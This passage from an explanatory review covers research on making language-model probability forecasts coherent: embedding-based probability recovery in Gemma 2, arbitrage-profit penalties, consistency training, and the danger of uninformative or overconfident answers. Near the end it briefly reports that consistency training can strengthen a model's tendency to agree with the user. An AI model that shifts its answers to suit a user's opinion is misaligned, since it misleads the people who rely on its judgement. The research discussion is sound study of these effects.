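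A person or another model must specify how the questions are related, and the method handles only three kinds of relation. Yuan and colleagues tested consistency on the same three kinds they used in training, so it is unknown whether the gains extend to conjunctions or conditionals. ArbitrageForecaster's corrections often failed to carry over from one rule to another.

### Probabilities recovered from inside a model

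A model could also represent a coherent probability internally but output an incoherent one. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for such a probability in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. They used 1,728 questions about dice, such as the chance of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and the complement of each. They recorded each question's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text in the model's final layer.

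They then trained a separate network to compress each embedding into a much shorter list and rebuild the original from it. In a second step, the network reversed the sign of the first number in the short list and had to produce the embedding of the complementary question. If the network can do this, that first number, *z*, behaves like log-odds, which also change sign when an event is replaced by its complement. The recovered probability is

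*e*^*z*/(1 + *e*^*z*).

The training used neither the correct probabilities nor the ones Gemma wrote. These are the results on 480 new questions:

| Probability | Average gap between the total and 1 | Mean squared error | Correlation with the correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.73 |
| Written, then divided by the pair's total | 0.002 | 0.101 | 0.71 |
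| Recovered from the embedding | 0.038 | 0.101 | 0.73 |
| Recovered without the sign-reversal step | 0.346 | 0.114 | 0.72 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the written ones but no more accurate. A mean squared error of 0.101 corresponds to a typical error of about 32 percentage points on questions with exact answers. Dividing the written answers by their total produced better coherence and about the same error, and it did not require looking inside the model.

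The results also don't establish that Gemma has a coherent credence. The sign-reversal step imposes the complement rule on whatever the network learns, and the coherence disappeared without that step. Asking about both events in one prompt and letting the model reason first worked better because it improved accuracy as well as coherence.

### Coherence as a training signal

Correcting answers afterwards leaves the model unchanged. Andrews suggests using the arbitrage profit as a penalty in training, which would require no outcomes or human labels. A developer would generate a set of linked questions, collect the model's answers, compute the arbitrage profit and adjust the model to reduce it. The set could include several wordings of each question, so that framing effects add to the penalty.

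The arbitrage profit tests every rule at once, so a model could not avoid the penalty by learning to satisfy only one, such as negation. Andrews argues for the penalty on theoretical grounds but does not train a model with it.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for consistency training more generally. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, but some failures are visible only when answers are compared. For example, a model that changes its answer to suit the user's opinion may give a reasonable-looking reply each time. Pres and colleagues also argue that checking whether two answers agree is often easier than specifying the right answer to either question.

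They describe three ways to add consistency to ordinary training. A developer can allow only models that satisfy the rules, subtract a penalty for violations, or use projection to find the consistent answers nearest to the model's own and train towards them. CORE, the method that trained image models on merged options, works similarly to the third.

### Coherent answers that carry no information

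A coherence penalty alone cannot distinguish a good forecast from an uninformative one. A model that gave each of three candidates a 1/3 chance in every election, and each pair a 2/3 chance, would incur no penalty. Andrews accepts this and presents the penalty as an addition to other training signals. Pres and colleagues warn of the same problem, for example in models that become so cautious they never contradict themselves.

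The penalty can also favour overconfidence. Hess and Levine consider probabilities read from a model's internal state, with random errors of a fixed size in the log-odds. The expected penalty, by either logarithmic distance, is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so it is about a third as large at 0.90 as at 0.50. More extreme probabilities would therefore reduce the penalty even if the model had learned nothing.

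One way to prevent empty answers is to penalize indecision as well. Hess and Levine describe an earlier method for finding beliefs inside a model that did this. It took the squared gap for an event and its complement and added the square of the smaller of the two probabilities. This term makes sense for factual statements that the model may know to be true or false, but in forecasting it would penalize an honest forecast of 50% for a coin toss.

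A better safeguard for forecasts is to keep the model close to its original answers, as Yuan and colleagues do. Suppose a model's answers for an event and its complement exceed 1 by *e* in total. Training minimizes the squared changes to the two answers plus λ times the squared excess that remains. The best solution lowers each answer by

λ*e*/(1 + 2λ).

With answers of 62% and 45%, *e* is 0.07. If λ is 1, the answers become about 59.7% and 42.7%. As λ grows, the drop in each answer approaches a limit of *e*/2, or 3.5 points, which is the change the projection makes. Without the term for the changes, any pair that sums to 1, such as 50% and 50%, would be an equally good solution. But that term also preserves errors that the two original answers share.

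The evidence so far suggests that models can become more consistent without their answers becoming uninformative, at least when training includes such safeguards. Yuan and colleagues' consistency term did not significantly reduce accuracy, and CORE's training made image models more coherent without making them less sure on average. Small models trained to act consistently across decision framings were also trained to match their own earlier probabilities. Consistency can also improve when training does not target it. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chandak and colleagues in which training on forecasting outcomes reduced violations of the 2024 consistency checks.

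GPT-5.1 satisfied every rule when Yuan and colleagues told it to, but its Brier score got 4% worse. This result came from an instruction rather than training, but it shows that a capable model can make its forecasts consistent and less accurate at the same time. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) cites an experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training reinforced a model's existing faults. Pres and colleagues report from the same work that such training can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with the user.

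Mathematical guarantees about consistency don't answer the question either. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a training loss that matches a model's short-range predictions to its longer-range ones. It proves that, under certain assumptions, a small enough loss makes the model's predictions approximately follow another rule of probability: the current prediction should equal the average of the predictions that will replace it. But a model that never changed its prediction would also follow this rule perfectly.

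Consistency requirements can sometimes rule out uninformative answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) has a model label examples, without human answers, so that each label is easy to predict from the others. Labelling every statement "true" would achieve this, so the method also requires logical consistency, which prevents the model from labelling both a statement and its negation true. If the model gives probabilities instead, the same rule still allows it to answer 50% every time, so a developer has to check which uninformative answers a set of rules allows.

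No one seems to have published the most direct test, which would be to train a forecasting model on a coherence penalty alone and track both its accuracy and the spread of its forecasts. Accuracy could be measured only once the outcomes were known, but the spread would immediately show any collapse towards equal probabilities.
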